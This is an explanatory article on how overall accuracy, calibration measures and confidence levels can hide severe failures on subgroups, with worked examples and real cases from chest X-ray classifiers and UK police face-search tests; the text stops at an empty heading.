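# Single accuracy figures and stated confidence levels as summaries of AI risk

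## What an accuracy figure and a confidence level say

Accuracy is the share of test cases that an AI system gets right, and the number that developers, buyers and journalists most often use to compare systems. An evaluator collects cases with known answers, such as X-rays that radiologists have already read, runs the system on them and counts the correct answers. If 950 of 1,000 answers are correct, the accuracy is 95% and the error rate is 5%. Many systems also attach a number to each answer, called the stated confidence. An image classifier computes a probability for the label it picks, and a chatbot can write that it is "99% sure". Users naturally read this number as the chance that the answer is right.

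Checking a stated confidence level takes many answers, because a single answer is either right or wrong. A confidence level therefore describes a whole set of cases, as an accuracy figure does. But people who rely on a system usually face one case, or one kind of case, and some errors hurt them far more than others. A small invented example shows how much the overall figure can differ from the risk they face.

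### Two systems with the same accuracy

Suppose an evaluator tests two systems, A and B, on the same 1,000 cases. Of these, 900 are common and 100 are rare, as in a clinic where one patient in ten has an unusual disease. Each system makes 50 errors, but the split between common and rare cases differs.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on 900 common cases | 45 (5%) | 10 (1.1%) |
| Errors on 100 rare cases | 5 (5%) | 40 (40%) |
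| Accuracy on all 1,000 cases | 95% | 95% |
| Total cost, at 1 per common error and 100 per rare error | 545 | 4,010 |

Overall accuracy is the average of the accuracies on each subgroup of test cases, weighted by the subgroup's size. Here the subgroups are the common cases and the rare ones, so B's overall accuracy is 0.9 × 98.9% + 0.1 × 60% = 95%. Because the rare cases have only a tenth of the weight, a few extra points of accuracy on the common cases can offset B's failures on four in ten of the rare ones.

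These weights come from the test set, and users may see a different mix of cases, which evaluators call a distribution shift. If rare cases made up 30% of the work, A would still be right 95% of the time, but B would drop to 87%. A shift can also make B the better choice, as it would be for someone who sees only common cases, because B gets almost 99% of those right.

How much the difference matters depends on the harm each kind of error does. Suppose an error on a common case counts as 1 unit of harm, because a patient has to come back for a second appointment, and an error on a rare case counts as 100, because a serious disease goes untreated. B's errors then do more than seven times as much harm as A's. The figure of 100 is arbitrary, but A does less harm than B whenever a rare error is more harmful than a common one.

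Law and engineering deal with this by including both probability and severity in risk. Article 3 of the EU's AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and the severity of that harm. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to AI agents, systems that carry out tasks such as editing files or managing a database. It multiplies the probability that an agent breaks a rule by the average severity of the breaches. The same calculation works for errors. A and B both have an error probability of 0.05, but the average severity of an error is 10.9 for A and 80.2 for B, so the expected severity per case is about 0.55 for A and 4.01 for B.

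An expected cost is also an average, so it can hide a rare but severe error. A third system that erred once in 1,000 cases, at a cost of 4,010, would have the same expected cost as B and an accuracy of 99.9%. Rabanser and colleagues similarly keep safety out of their overall reliability score, because averaging it with other qualities could obscure the risk from an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1%.

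### Calibration and how evaluators measure it

Now let both systems state 95% confidence on every case. To find out whether such statements deserve trust, an evaluator looks at calibration, the agreement between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right at that confidence. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, illustrate it with 100 predictions at a confidence of 0.8, of which 80 should be right. In symbols, a system is perfectly calibrated if, for every value p between 0 and 1,

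P(answer is right | stated confidence = p) = p.

Calibration is usually shown in a reliability diagram. The evaluator sorts answers into bins of similar confidence, such as 0–10% and 10–20%, and plots each bin's accuracy against its confidence. A perfectly calibrated system's points lie on the diagonal, and points below it indicate overconfidence. Guo and colleagues used these diagrams to compare a five-layer image classifier with a 110-layer one. The larger network was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy, while the smaller network's confidence roughly matched its accuracy.

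Expected calibration error, or ECE, boils the diagram down to one number. It is the average gap between confidence and accuracy over the bins, with each bin weighted by its share of the answers:

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / n) × |accₘ − confₘ|

Here n is the number of answers, nₘ is the number in bin m, and accₘ and confₘ are the accuracy and mean confidence in that bin. If a system gives 600 answers at 90% confidence and gets 540 right, its accuracy matches its confidence and that bin adds nothing to the ECE. If it gives another 400 at 70% confidence and gets 240 right, its accuracy in that bin is 60%, which is 10 points below its confidence. The ECE is then 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.04.

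For A and B the sum has a single term, because all 1,000 answers fall in one bin. Both have 95% accuracy and 95% confidence, so the ECE is zero for each. But B is right on only 60% of rare cases and almost 99% of common ones. It is therefore overconfident by 35 points on a tenth of the cases and underconfident by 3.9 points on the rest. Weighted by the share of cases, each error comes to 3.5 points, so the two cancel. Average calibration can hide the same failure that average accuracy hides. Rescaling the confidence, a common repair, would not help B, because it would change 95% to the same number for rare and common cases.

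Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, looked for this kind of cancellation in real language models. For each answer, they subtracted the stated confidence from the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). They then trained a small network to place questions with similar differences near one another, and averaged the differences among neighbours. This let them find regions of over- and underconfidence without knowing beforehand which kinds of question to compare. They tested twelve base models, which have not yet been trained to be assistants, on four datasets, giving 48 combinations. In 18 of these, the calibration error in the worse of the two regions exceeded the overall error by at least 0.06, and that region held 41% of the test cases on average. But some models were overconfident on nearly all kinds of question, and for them the overall error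 is a fair indication of the problem.

One way to divide the cases is by difficulty. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models from 2024 and 2025 and found an average stated confidence of 88% against an accuracy of 79%. The models look overconfident by nine points, but nearly all of them were underconfident on the easier question sets. The paper also includes a task that varied only the difficulty. Given a person's sex and an age the person had reached, each model guessed the age at death and stated the probability that the guess was within a set number of years. US life tables supplied the true probability. For a guess within one year, the models stated 34.2% on average, and the true figure was 9.6%. For a guess within twenty years, they stated 80.5%, and the true figure was 92.0%. Their confidence changed with difficulty,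 but too little. System B is the extreme case, since it states 95% regardless of difficulty.

*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017) introduced a stricter requirement, multicalibration, under which a system must be calibrated on every subgroup in a chosen collection. If the subgroups are the common cases and the rare cases, A passes and B fails. But somebody has to choose the collection, and it may not include the subgroup that matters.

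Calibration is useful mainly because it lets people act on a probability without adjusting it. Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, a survey of the theory, use the example of deciding whether to carry an umbrella. If carrying one on a dry day is a loss of 0.1 and getting wet is a loss of 0.9, the best rule is to carry it whenever the chance of rain is at least 10%. They prove that a person who has only a calibrated forecast to go on can do no better than follow that rule as if the forecast were the true probability.

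The proof assumes that the payoff depends only on the action and the outcome. In the two-system example, it also depends on the kind of case, so the guarantee doesn't hold. Suppose a specialist can check any answer with perfect reliability at a cost of 10. A user with a rare case sees "95%", calculates an expected loss of 0.05 × 100 = 5, and skips the check. That is the right decision with system A, but with system B the true expected loss is 40. Over the 100 rare cases, the user of system B loses 4,000, whereas checking would have cost 1,000.

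ECE has technical weaknesses too. It does not show whether a system is over- or underconfident, so Michael and colleagues also reported the plain difference between confidence and accuracy. It can also change sharply when the probabilities barely move. Gopalan and Hu describe two equally likely cases, one where an event never happens and one where it always does. A system that gives the event a probability of 50% in both cases has an ECE of zero. If it moves to 49.9% in the first and 50.1% in the second, which is a slight improvement, the exact ECE rises to 0.499. Grouping predictions into bins does not fix this, because the result then depends on whether a bin boundary falls at 50%. Several newer measures smooth the calculation for this reason.

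### Telling right answers from wrong ones

Calibration is also possible without knowing anything about the particular case. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide about today. Gopalan and Hu point out that a predictor that always gives the base rate, the average outcome, meets the definition of calibration as fully as the best possible predictor. A and B likewise give their own average accuracy as their confidence in every case, which doesn't help a user identify which 50 of the 1,000 answers to distrust.

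The missing quality is discrimination, or how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, whatever its absolute level. The usual measure, AUROC, is the share of all pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which the right answer has the higher confidence, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 1 means perfect separation, and random confidence would give 0.5. A and B both score 0.5 because every pair is a tie.

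Suppose B's developers change its confidence to 98.9% on common cases and 60% on rare ones. The ECE stays at zero, the AUROC rises to 0.87, and the confidence matches B's accuracy within each subgroup. B still makes the same 50 errors, but a user can see where to be careful. If the specialist checks all the rare cases, the total cost falls from 4,010 to 1,010.

A system can also discriminate well but be badly calibrated. If it stated 70% confidence on every right answer and 50% on every wrong one, it would have a perfect AUROC of 1, but at 95% accuracy its ECE would be 0.31.

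The Brier score takes in both qualities. It is the mean squared difference between the stated probability cᵢ and the outcome yᵢ, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong:

Brier score = (1/n) × Σᵢ (cᵢ − yᵢ)²

A lower Brier score is better. A and B both score 0.0475 at a flat 95% confidence, so this measure does not distinguish them either. B scores 0.034 with its corrected confidence, because the added discrimination lowers the score.

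The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the probability they actually believe. A line of algebra shows why. If the true probability is q and the forecaster states p, the expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The last term does not depend on the forecaster, and the squared term is smallest, at zero, when p = q. If the score used plain distance instead of squared distance, forecasters could lower their expected penalty by exaggerating. With q = 0.7, an honest forecaster would expect a penalty of 0.42, and one who claimed certainty would expect only 0.30. The same algebra shows a limit of the Brier score with very rare events. If a disaster has a probability of 1 in 10,000, a forecaster who calls it impossible expects a penalty only one hundred-millionth of a point higher than one who states the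 true probability.

### Confidence as an interval

So far, "confidence" has meant a probability that a system attaches to one answer. The word has two other uses in AI evaluation, both concerning intervals. A model estimating a quantity can give a range with a confidence level, such as 95% confidence that a river is between 800 and 1,000 kilometres long. An evaluator can also put an interval around a test score. For an accuracy of 95% on 1,000 cases, the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 93.6% to 96.4%, which allows for chance in the selection of test cases. The section on benchmark scores examines how well such intervals work.

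For intervals, statisticians distinguish the nominal level, which is the confidence the model or method states, from the coverage, which is the share of intervals that contain the true value. If a model gives 200 ranges at a nominal level of 95% and 130 of them contain the true value, its coverage is 65%. As in calibration, the stated confidence is compared with the observed frequency, and a model can make the two match without being informative. A model that answered "between zero and a billion kilometres" nineteen times out of twenty, and gave an absurdly wrong range the twentieth time, would have 95% coverage. The width of the intervals therefore matters too. The discussion of language models' own intervals also covers conformal prediction, which sets the width from past errors.

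The 95% in the evaluator's interval describes the procedure used to compute it. If many evaluators each drew a fresh test set and computed an interval this way, about 95% of the intervals would contain the system's true accuracy. The 95% is not the probability that any one of the system's answers is correct. A report on system B could truthfully give 95% as the system's accuracy, its stated confidence and the level of the interval around its score, even though a patient with a rare disease would face a 40% chance of a wrong answer.

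### Why evaluators use single numbers

Single numbers are still useful. Somebody who must buy either A or B has to rank them in the end, and a long table does not do that. Even the comparison of 545 with 4,010 condenses each system into one figure. The European Commission's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators*, published with the OECD in 2008, covers indices that rank countries. It lists among the advantages of a single index that it is easier to read than many separate indicators, shows progress over time, and supports decisions. In their criticism, Rabanser and colleagues grant that an average success rate also gives AI developers a clear target to optimise.

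The *Handbook* also reports the main objection, that the weights in any such index are arbitrary, and warns that an index may hide serious failings in some dimensions if its construction is not transparent. Accuracy also involves a choice of weights, because it implicitly gives every error the same weight. For the clinic in the example, equal weights are a worse choice than a rough guess at how bad each kind of error is.

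There is good evidence that single scores rank models well. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, reviews the history of ImageNet, the image collection that drove much of the progress of the 2010s. Models that did better on ImageNet also did better on many other datasets. Researchers even assembled a deliberately different collection of noisy web images, trained the main models of the period on it from scratch, and got the same order. The accuracies themselves did not carry over, even between similar datasets. A score is therefore a better guide to which of two systems is stronger than to how often either will fail in use, and risk depends on how often they fail. According to the essay, rankings have become less stable for language models, whose benchmarks combine many tasks. Adding a few weak models to the comparison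 can change the order at the top.

A modest remedy is to report a calibration measure alongside accuracy. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, point out that standard calibration measures need only a confidence score for each test question and whether the answer was right. Most benchmarks already supply both, yet non-specialist researchers regularly present new models without checking calibration. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, also want calibration measures to become standard in benchmark reports. That would be informative for most models, but A and B would both show an accuracy of 95% and an expected calibration error (ECE) of zero, and a reader would need separate results for common and rare cases to see any difference.

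## Chest X-ray classifiers: patients hidden by the average

System B is fictional, but some real medical classifiers behave like it. The best-known case concerns pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, which radiologists diagnose from chest X-rays. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) studied a neural network that reproduced a well-known earlier result on a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. A radiologist on the team reviewed the network's errors and noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it had missed were in patients without a chest drain, the tube doctors insert to treat the condition.

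The radiologist then marked which test images showed a drain, and the team compared the network's AUC on the two groups. AUC is the AUROC of the previous section, applied here to diseased and healthy images instead of right and wrong answers. The network scored 0.87 overall, 0.94 on collapsed lungs with a drain and 0.77 on those without. Because 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set had a drain, the overall score mainly reflected patients who had already been treated. The network did worst on the patients who most needed a diagnosis, since an untreated collapsed lung can kill, whereas a treated one is usually harmless.

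This problem is called hidden stratification. A label such as "collapsed lung" covers several kinds of case that the dataset does not distinguish, and poor results on one kind may not show in the average. Here the cause was a spurious correlation between the diagnosis and a feature that is not part of the disease. A classifier can also do badly on a subgroup just because its cases are harder to diagnose. A hip-fracture network in the same paper found 98% of all fractures but only 90% of the subtle ones.

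Newer networks still rely on drains. Li, Dapamede and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Quality and Adaptability of Medical Foundation Models*, tested eight foundation models, which are large image networks that developers can reuse for many tasks. They trained a simple classifier on top of each to find small lung collapses. One model found 97% of them when a drain was in the image, but none of the eight did better than guessing when there was no drain. Retraining the whole network raised that model to 72% on images without drains. Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, found that five of six models trained on both images and text did worse without drains, while the sixth was no better than chance at finding collapsed lungs in the first place.

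A gap between subgroups can come largely from using one threshold for everybody, rather than from a classifier reading one group's images less well. *Revisiting Performance Claims for Chest X-Ray Models Using Clinical Context* (2025) groups patients by how likely a disease seemed before the X-ray. With a shared threshold, classifiers found 27% of collapsed lungs in the quarter of patients with the lowest prior suspicion and 60% in the quarter with the highest. With a separate threshold for each group, set to give false alarms on 5% of its healthy patients, the figures were 43% and 45%.

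### Accuracy on the line

Hospitals often use classifiers that developers trained elsewhere, on different patients and equipment. A buyer who cannot test every candidate locally wants to know whether the best model in the old setting will also be the best in the new one. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found that it usually will be. They trained more than 3,000 models, measured each one's accuracy in its training setting and in a different one, and plotted one accuracy against the other. After a transformation that stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, the points fell close to a straight line. For a re-creation of the ImageNet test set, the line explained 99.6% of the variation between models. As in the ImageNet comparisons of the previous section, accuracy often dropped but the order of the models hardly changed.

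Some datasets did not follow the line. On tissue samples from breast cancer patients, models with 95% accuracy at the original hospitals ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% at a new one. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found real data on which models that did better in the old setting did worse in the new one. Still, many researchers took the line as a sign that spurious correlations matter little in practice. A model that relies on drains should gain accuracy where drains are common and lose it where they are rare, which would push it off the line.

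Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, argue that averaging over the new setting hides such losses. The MIT team presented the work at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Their method, OODSelect, looks for cases on which the order of the models reverses ("OOD" stands for "out of distribution", meaning data from a new setting). It has five steps:

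1. Train hundreds or thousands of models on data from the old setting, varying the network design, the starting weights and the training options.
2. Measure each model's accuracy on held-back cases from the old setting.
3. Run every model on every case from the new setting, and record 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.
4. Choose a subset size S, and search for S cases on which the models that did better in the old setting do worse.
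5. Repeat for other sizes, and look for the largest subset with a correlation of −0.3 or lower.

Nobody could try every possible subset of 70,000 images, so the search in step 4 gives each case j a weight sⱼ between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights gradually to minimise

corr(a, b(s)) + λ(S − Σⱼ sⱼ)².

Here a lists the models' accuracies in the old setting and b(s) lists their accuracies on the weighted cases, both transformed as in Miller and colleagues. The second term keeps the total weight close to S, and λ sets how strictly it does so.

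The chest X-ray models were trained on four public collections to tell whether an image shows any abnormal finding. A fifth collection, from a single institution, served as the new setting. The other datasets cover tumour tissue, online comments, photographs and sketches.

| Task in the new setting | Models | Cases | Largest reversed subset | Correlation, all cases | Correlation, subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
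| Chest X-rays | 1,800 | 71,433 | 55,000 (75%) | 0.85 | −0.46 |
| Toxic online comments | 710 | 52,823 | 25,000 (50%) | 0.98 | −0.96 |
| Tumour tissue, hospital 5 | 944 | 146,722 | 60,000 (40%) | 0.80 | −0.62 |
| Objects in photographs | 4,200 | 2,656 | 800 (30%) | 0.95 | −0.33 |
| Tumour tissue, hospital 4 | 944 | 129,838 | 35,000 (25%) | 0.99 | −0.54 |
| Animals in camera-trap photos | 2,980 | 6,122 | 1,500 (25%) | 0.89 | −0.40 |
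| Objects in sketches | 2,804 | 3,929 | 250 (6%) | 0.81 | −0.30 |

The percentages use the paper's rounding (55,000 of 71,433 is really 77%). Smaller subsets can show a much stronger reversal. The correlation was −0.99 for 10,000 of the chest X-rays but close to zero for 60,000.

Jarvis (2026), in *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, quotes one of the researchers, Marzyeh Ghassemi, as saying that the best average model "could be the worst model for 6-75 percent of the new data". However, the correlation of −0.46 is a tendency among 1,800 models and does not mean that the best one on average ranks last on the new data. The percentage also refers to a group over which results are averaged, so a model can be worse for the group without being worse on every case in it. Suppose model C gets 80 of 100 cases right and model D gets 75. Both are right on 65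 cases, only C on 15, only D on 10, and neither on the other 10. Without the 15 cases that only C gets right, D leads by 75 to 65 on the remaining 85. D is then the better model for a group that holds 85% of the cases, yet it beats C on only 10 of them. Similarly, many of the 55,000 X-rays may make no difference to the ranking.

### Could the reversals be noise?

The example also shows the danger of choosing cases after seeing the errors. Even if C and D differed only by luck, an evaluator could find a large group on which D does better. Salaudeen and colleagues guard against this mainly by splitting the models. They use 60% of the models to choose the cases, another 20% to tune the search, and the remaining 20%, which they did not use in the selection, to calculate the final correlations. If a subset reflected only chance errors by the first models, the reversal would disappear in the last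 ones.

As a check, they also drew random subsets of the chest X-rays, and the correlation stayed positive. When they used some families of network to select the X-rays and tested other families on them, the reversal was weaker but still there. Rank correlation, which a few extreme models cannot distort much, also reversed in five of the seven datasets. For the sketches and the tissue from hospital 5, it stayed positive at the subset sizes in the table, so the evidence for a reversal in those two cases is weak.

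The authors held out models but not images, so wrong labels could also explain the pattern. If an X-ray is mislabeled, a more accurate model is more likely to give the true answer and be marked wrong. New models would repeat the pattern, so splitting the models cannot rule this out. The authors respond that the correlation is near zero on the images that models most often get wrong. That holds for small subsets, but on the 7,500 hardest chest X-rays the correlation was −0.44. *Self-Ensemble Post Learning for Noisy Domain Generalization* (2025) cites a finding by Sanyal and colleagues that noisy data and irrelevant features can together make the line slope downward.

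There is some evidence that the selected X-rays have a medical pattern. Of these X-rays, 68% had a label for less common conditions of the pleura, the lining around the lungs, compared with 61% of the whole collection. The mix of sex, race and support devices also differed. These differences are too small to explain the reversal on their own. The reversal did not appear in vision-language models, which the authors had not trained on the old setting. Their correlations on the selected subsets ranged from 0.62 to 1.00. The authors warn against taking this as robustness, because the models' training data may have included both settings or neither.

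Accuracy on the line remains a good guide for choosing a model. Over all cases, the correlation was at least 0.80 in every dataset, and Salaudeen and colleagues write in their NeurIPS abstract only that the line "can be" an artifact of averaging. The line can also hold for a disadvantaged subgroup, as it did when Miller and colleagues scored satellite-image models by their accuracy in the worst-performing region of the world. A hospital that must pick one model and has no labelled images of its own should usually take the one with the best accuracy elsewhere, but it still won't know which of its patients the model will fail.

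### Calibration by age

Confidence levels can hide patients too. Kelly and Smyth (2022), in *Variable-Based Calibration for Machine Learning Classifiers*, introduced a measure of this, the variable-based calibration error. An evaluator calculates it like the ECE, but sorts the cases by age or some other variable instead of by confidence. For each value v, the error is the gap between accuracy and average confidence among cases with that value,

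VCE(v) = |accuracy(v) − mean confidence(v)|,

and the overall figure is the average of these gaps over all cases.

One network predicts cardiovascular disease from patient records. After a standard recalibration, its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.74% and its reliability diagram looked almost perfect. Yet it was underconfident by five points or more for younger patients and clearly overconfident for older ones. Another model, which predicts income from census records, had an ECE of 1.65%, but its calibration error was 9.59% when measured by age, with a gap of 23 points at the worst age.

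Over- and underconfidence can cancel in the ECE, as they did for system B. Kelly and Smyth prove that with two possible answers this can hide a variable-based error of 25 points. This happens, for instance, if a classifier states 75% confidence on every case but is right about all of the younger half of patients and only 50% of the older half. The ECE and the variable-based error are equal if a model is overconfident at every age and every confidence level, as the income model was before recalibration, when both errors were 20.67%. Recalibration removed most of the ECE but left almost half of the error by age.

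Recalibrating the income model separately for each age band cut the error by age to 2.11% and left the ECE at 1.64%. This method handles one variable at a time and needs enough labelled cases in every band. Multicalibration, the stricter requirement from the previous section, covers many overlapping groups at once, so evaluators need data on all of them.

### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is to publish results by subgroup. *The Average Patient Fallacy* (2025), a page from a group at Massachusetts General Hospital, proposes reporting the difference in performance between common and rare cases, along with a separate calibration error for rare cases. For system B, the difference in performance would be 39 points.

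Test sets contain few rare cases, so estimates of a model's accuracy on them are imprecise. The hip-fracture study had only 38 subtle fractures, of which the network missed about four. The 95% interval for its success rate on such fractures runs from about 76% to 96%. *KAISEN* (2026), a paper on audits of clinical risk models, simulates how many patients an evaluator needs to detect a five-point difference in sensitivity, the share of true cases that a model finds. With 500 patients per group, the chance of detecting the difference was 9%, and with 8,000 it was 73%. Detecting a difference half as large takes about four times as many patients. The median subgroup in the paper's benchmark had 308 patients, and the smallest, Black patients without insurance, had 30.

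Large gaps are easier to find, but detection still depends on subgroup size. In *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026), a test detected a planted gap of 0.15 in about 9% of runs when the subgroup had 5 people and about 95% when it had 120. The paper recommends treating a subgroup without a detected gap as unresolved. This is sensible because finding no significant difference among 30 patients is almost no evidence of equal treatment.

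Worst-group accuracy summarises the subgroup results in a single number, the accuracy on the subgroup where a system does worst. It is 95% for system A and 60% for system B, so it ranks them correctly where the average could not. Developers can also train for it with GroupDRO, a method that minimises the loss on the worst group. But the lowest of many noisy estimates is usually too low. If a classifier is 90% accurate on each of 20 subgroups and an evaluator tests 50 patients from each, the worst subgroup will typically show about 82%. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026) gives a real example, in which the largest estimated gap between two models fell in a subgroup with very uncertain results. Its simulations also show that standard confidence intervals are unreliable for subgroups of fewer than about 200.

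Testing many subgroups also produces false discoveries. At the usual 5% significance level, 78 comparisons would yield about four false alarms even if the classifier performed equally well on every group. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) compares each subgroup with all other patients and applies the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of comparisons. With 78 comparisons, the threshold would be 0.06%, and the tests would miss many real gaps in small groups. *SubROC* (2025) is less strict. It searches one part of the data for subgroups on which the classifier performs poorly, tests them on another, and limits the expected share of false alarms among its findings.

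None of this helps if nobody has labelled the subgroup. GroupDRO needs group labels for training, and *Beyond Metadata* (2026) points out that medical datasets often lack them. Automated searches, known as slice discovery, try to find subgroups without labels by grouping images that a network represents similarly and looking for groups with many errors. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried a simple version on the collapsed lungs. Drains appeared in 17% of images in the high-error group and 84% of images in the low-error group, which would have given a radiologist a strong hint. The same method did not separate the known subgroups in a collection of bone and joint X-rays. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) suggests that such searches can fail because training teaches networks to ignore variation irrelevant to the task, so their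 internal representations may not separate the images that cause errors.

A search can also find a group that is not really a problem. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) cites evidence that models which do badly on an automatically found group often do well on the full group it seems to represent. If a search turns up forty misread X-rays of patients with pacemakers, the classifier may still read most pacemaker patients' X-rays correctly. To find out, someone has to collect and label a representative sample of X-rays from pacemaker patients.

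## Police face searches: error rates by group and the number of false matches

Police photographs usually come with a record of the person's age, sex and ethnicity, so differences in error rates between groups are easier to find than in the chest X-rays, where nobody had labelled the drains. A face search can miss the right person or return the wrong one, and whoever configures the software decides how many errors of each kind to accept.

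### Scores and thresholds

A face search starts with a probe image, such as a still from a shop's security camera. A neural network converts the image into a list of numbers, which should be similar for two photographs of the same person. The software scores how similar this list is to the one for every stored face. It returns the highest-scoring faces, often only those above a threshold the operator has set. Live systems compare every passer-by on camera with a watchlist and alert an officer when a score exceeds the threshold.

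A similarity score is not the probability that two photographs show the same person, though a score such as 0.9 looks like a stated confidence. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports tests of the software that UK police now use, at thresholds between 0.7 and 0.9. Scores from the planned replacement run from about 1,000 to 19,000.

Evaluators report two error rates. The false positive rate is how often a search returns someone when the person searched for is not in the database. The false negative rate is how often a search fails to return a person who is in the database, and the detection rate is how often it succeeds. Raising the score threshold removes false matches but also removes true matches with low scores, so the false positive rate falls and the false negative rate rises.

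The software therefore has no single accuracy figure until someone sets the threshold. A search can be counted as correct if it returns the right person, or nobody when the person is not in the database. By that count, the current police software was right in about 83% of the laboratory's searches at a threshold of 0.70, 99% at 0.85 and 96% at 0.90, with the same photographs each time. Even at a fixed threshold, the figure depends on the share of searches that are for people in the database, which was a little under half in this test.

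### When most alerts are wrong

Suppose a live system scans 100,000 faces, and 10 of them belong to wanted people. The system detects 90% of wanted people and has a false positive rate of 0.1%.

- True alerts: 10 × 0.9 = 9
- False alerts: 99,990 × 0.001 ≈ 100
- Share of alerts that are right: 9 / 109 ≈ 8%

The system is right about 99.9% of the faces, yet eleven of every twelve people it flags are not wanted. A camera that never raised an alert would do better on accuracy, at 99.99%. In general, if π is the share of wanted people in the crowd, d the detection rate and f the false positive rate,

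share of alerts that are right = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f).

The share π is called the base rate, and the proportion of correct alerts depends on it as much as on the software. If the same crowd included 1,000 wanted people, 90% of alerts would be correct.

The average false positive rate can also hide a higher rate for one group, as average accuracy did for system B. Suppose the rate is 0.5% for 10,000 of the people in the crowd and 0.056% for the other 90,000. The average is still 0.1%, but a tenth of the crowd accounts for half of the false alerts. If one of the ten wanted people belongs to that group, about 2% of the alerts on its members are right, compared with 14% of the alerts on everyone else.

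A good live system can have a false positive rate far below 0.1%. Police in Western Australia reported nine incorrect alerts in a five-month trial that scanned 1,380,882 faces and led to 122 arrests, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Facial Recognition Wrongful Arrest Risk, HMICFRS* (2026). That is about one per 153,000 faces. For someone an officer has just stopped, the relevant figure is the share of alerts that were wrong, which would be about 7% if each arrest followed one correct alert and no other alerts were correct. Civil Liberties Australia disputes how the police calculated their error rate.

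### The National Physical Laboratory's test

The UK Home Office commissioned the National Physical Laboratory, the country's measurement institute, to test the face-search software used with the Police National Database. Police forces use these searches after a crime to identify an unknown face. The software is version 5.5 of a Cognitec product.

The probe images showed 401 volunteers from acting agencies and the Police Cadets. Some were formal portraits in the style of custody photographs, and others were smartphone pictures, camera snapshots and selfies. The database held about 180,000 real custody photographs, with equal numbers of men and women from three ethnic groups. The database also contained a photograph of the volunteer in 3,513 searches but not in another 3,914, where any match above the threshold was therefore false.

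With no threshold, the software put the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches (99.9%). But without a threshold, every search for someone not in the database returns a list of wrong people. The table gives the results with thresholds, and its last six columns show false positive rates by the sex and ethnicity of the person in the probe image.

| Threshold | Detection rate | False positives, all | White men | White women | Black men | Black women | Asian men | Asian women |
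|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.2% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.4% | 9.9% | 5.3% | 3.0% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 1.6% | 3.2% | 6.2% | 38.5% | 15.8% | 20.9% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 8.4% | 14.9% | 26.8% | 71.6% | 38.6% | 48.0% |

At 0.80, the average error rate was 2.7%, but hardly anyone faced a rate close to that. The rate was 9.9% for Black women and close to zero for white people of either sex. A breakdown by ethnicity alone would have shown 5.5% for Black people and hidden that nearly all of these errors involved women. The rate also differed by age. It was 5.2% for people in their twenties and 0.1% for those over 42.

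There is clearly a gap, but its exact size is uncertain because the test included only 60 Black women, each photographed several times. The laboratory's standard error gives a 95% interval of roughly 5% to 15% for their rate. The rate for white women is based on so few false matches that the ratio between the two rates, about 100 to 1, could easily be half or several times as large.

At 0.90 the false positives disappeared, but the software then found 98% of Asian volunteers, 91% of white ones and 87% of Black ones. A missed match leaves the person in the probe image unidentified and the crime unsolved, while a false match can make a suspect of someone in the database who has nothing to do with the case. Since false matches tend to share the sex and ethnicity of the person in the probe image, a Black woman with an old custody photograph is more likely to be falsely matched when police search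 for another Black woman.

The number of false matches in each group also depends on how often police search for people in that group. The laboratory recalculated its results at a threshold of 0.70 as if the probe images matched the mix of people police arrest, most of whom are white men. The chance that a search for someone who isn't in the database returns a match fell from 34% to 13%, and white men's share of the top-ranked false matches rose from 4% to 29%. The laboratory concludes that the mix of searches can affect people's risk more than bias in the algorithm does. The bias was still visible in this calculation, where Black women accounted for 1% of the arrests but 9% of the false matches.

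The Police National Database holds about 19 million images, over a hundred times as many as the test database, so none of these rates applies directly to real searches. A larger database contains more lookalikes. If every comparison had the same small, independent chance of producing a false match, a rate of 2.7% with 180,000 images would become 94% with 19 million. This is only a rough guide, since comparisons are not independent and some software adjusts its scores for database size.

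### Better algorithms

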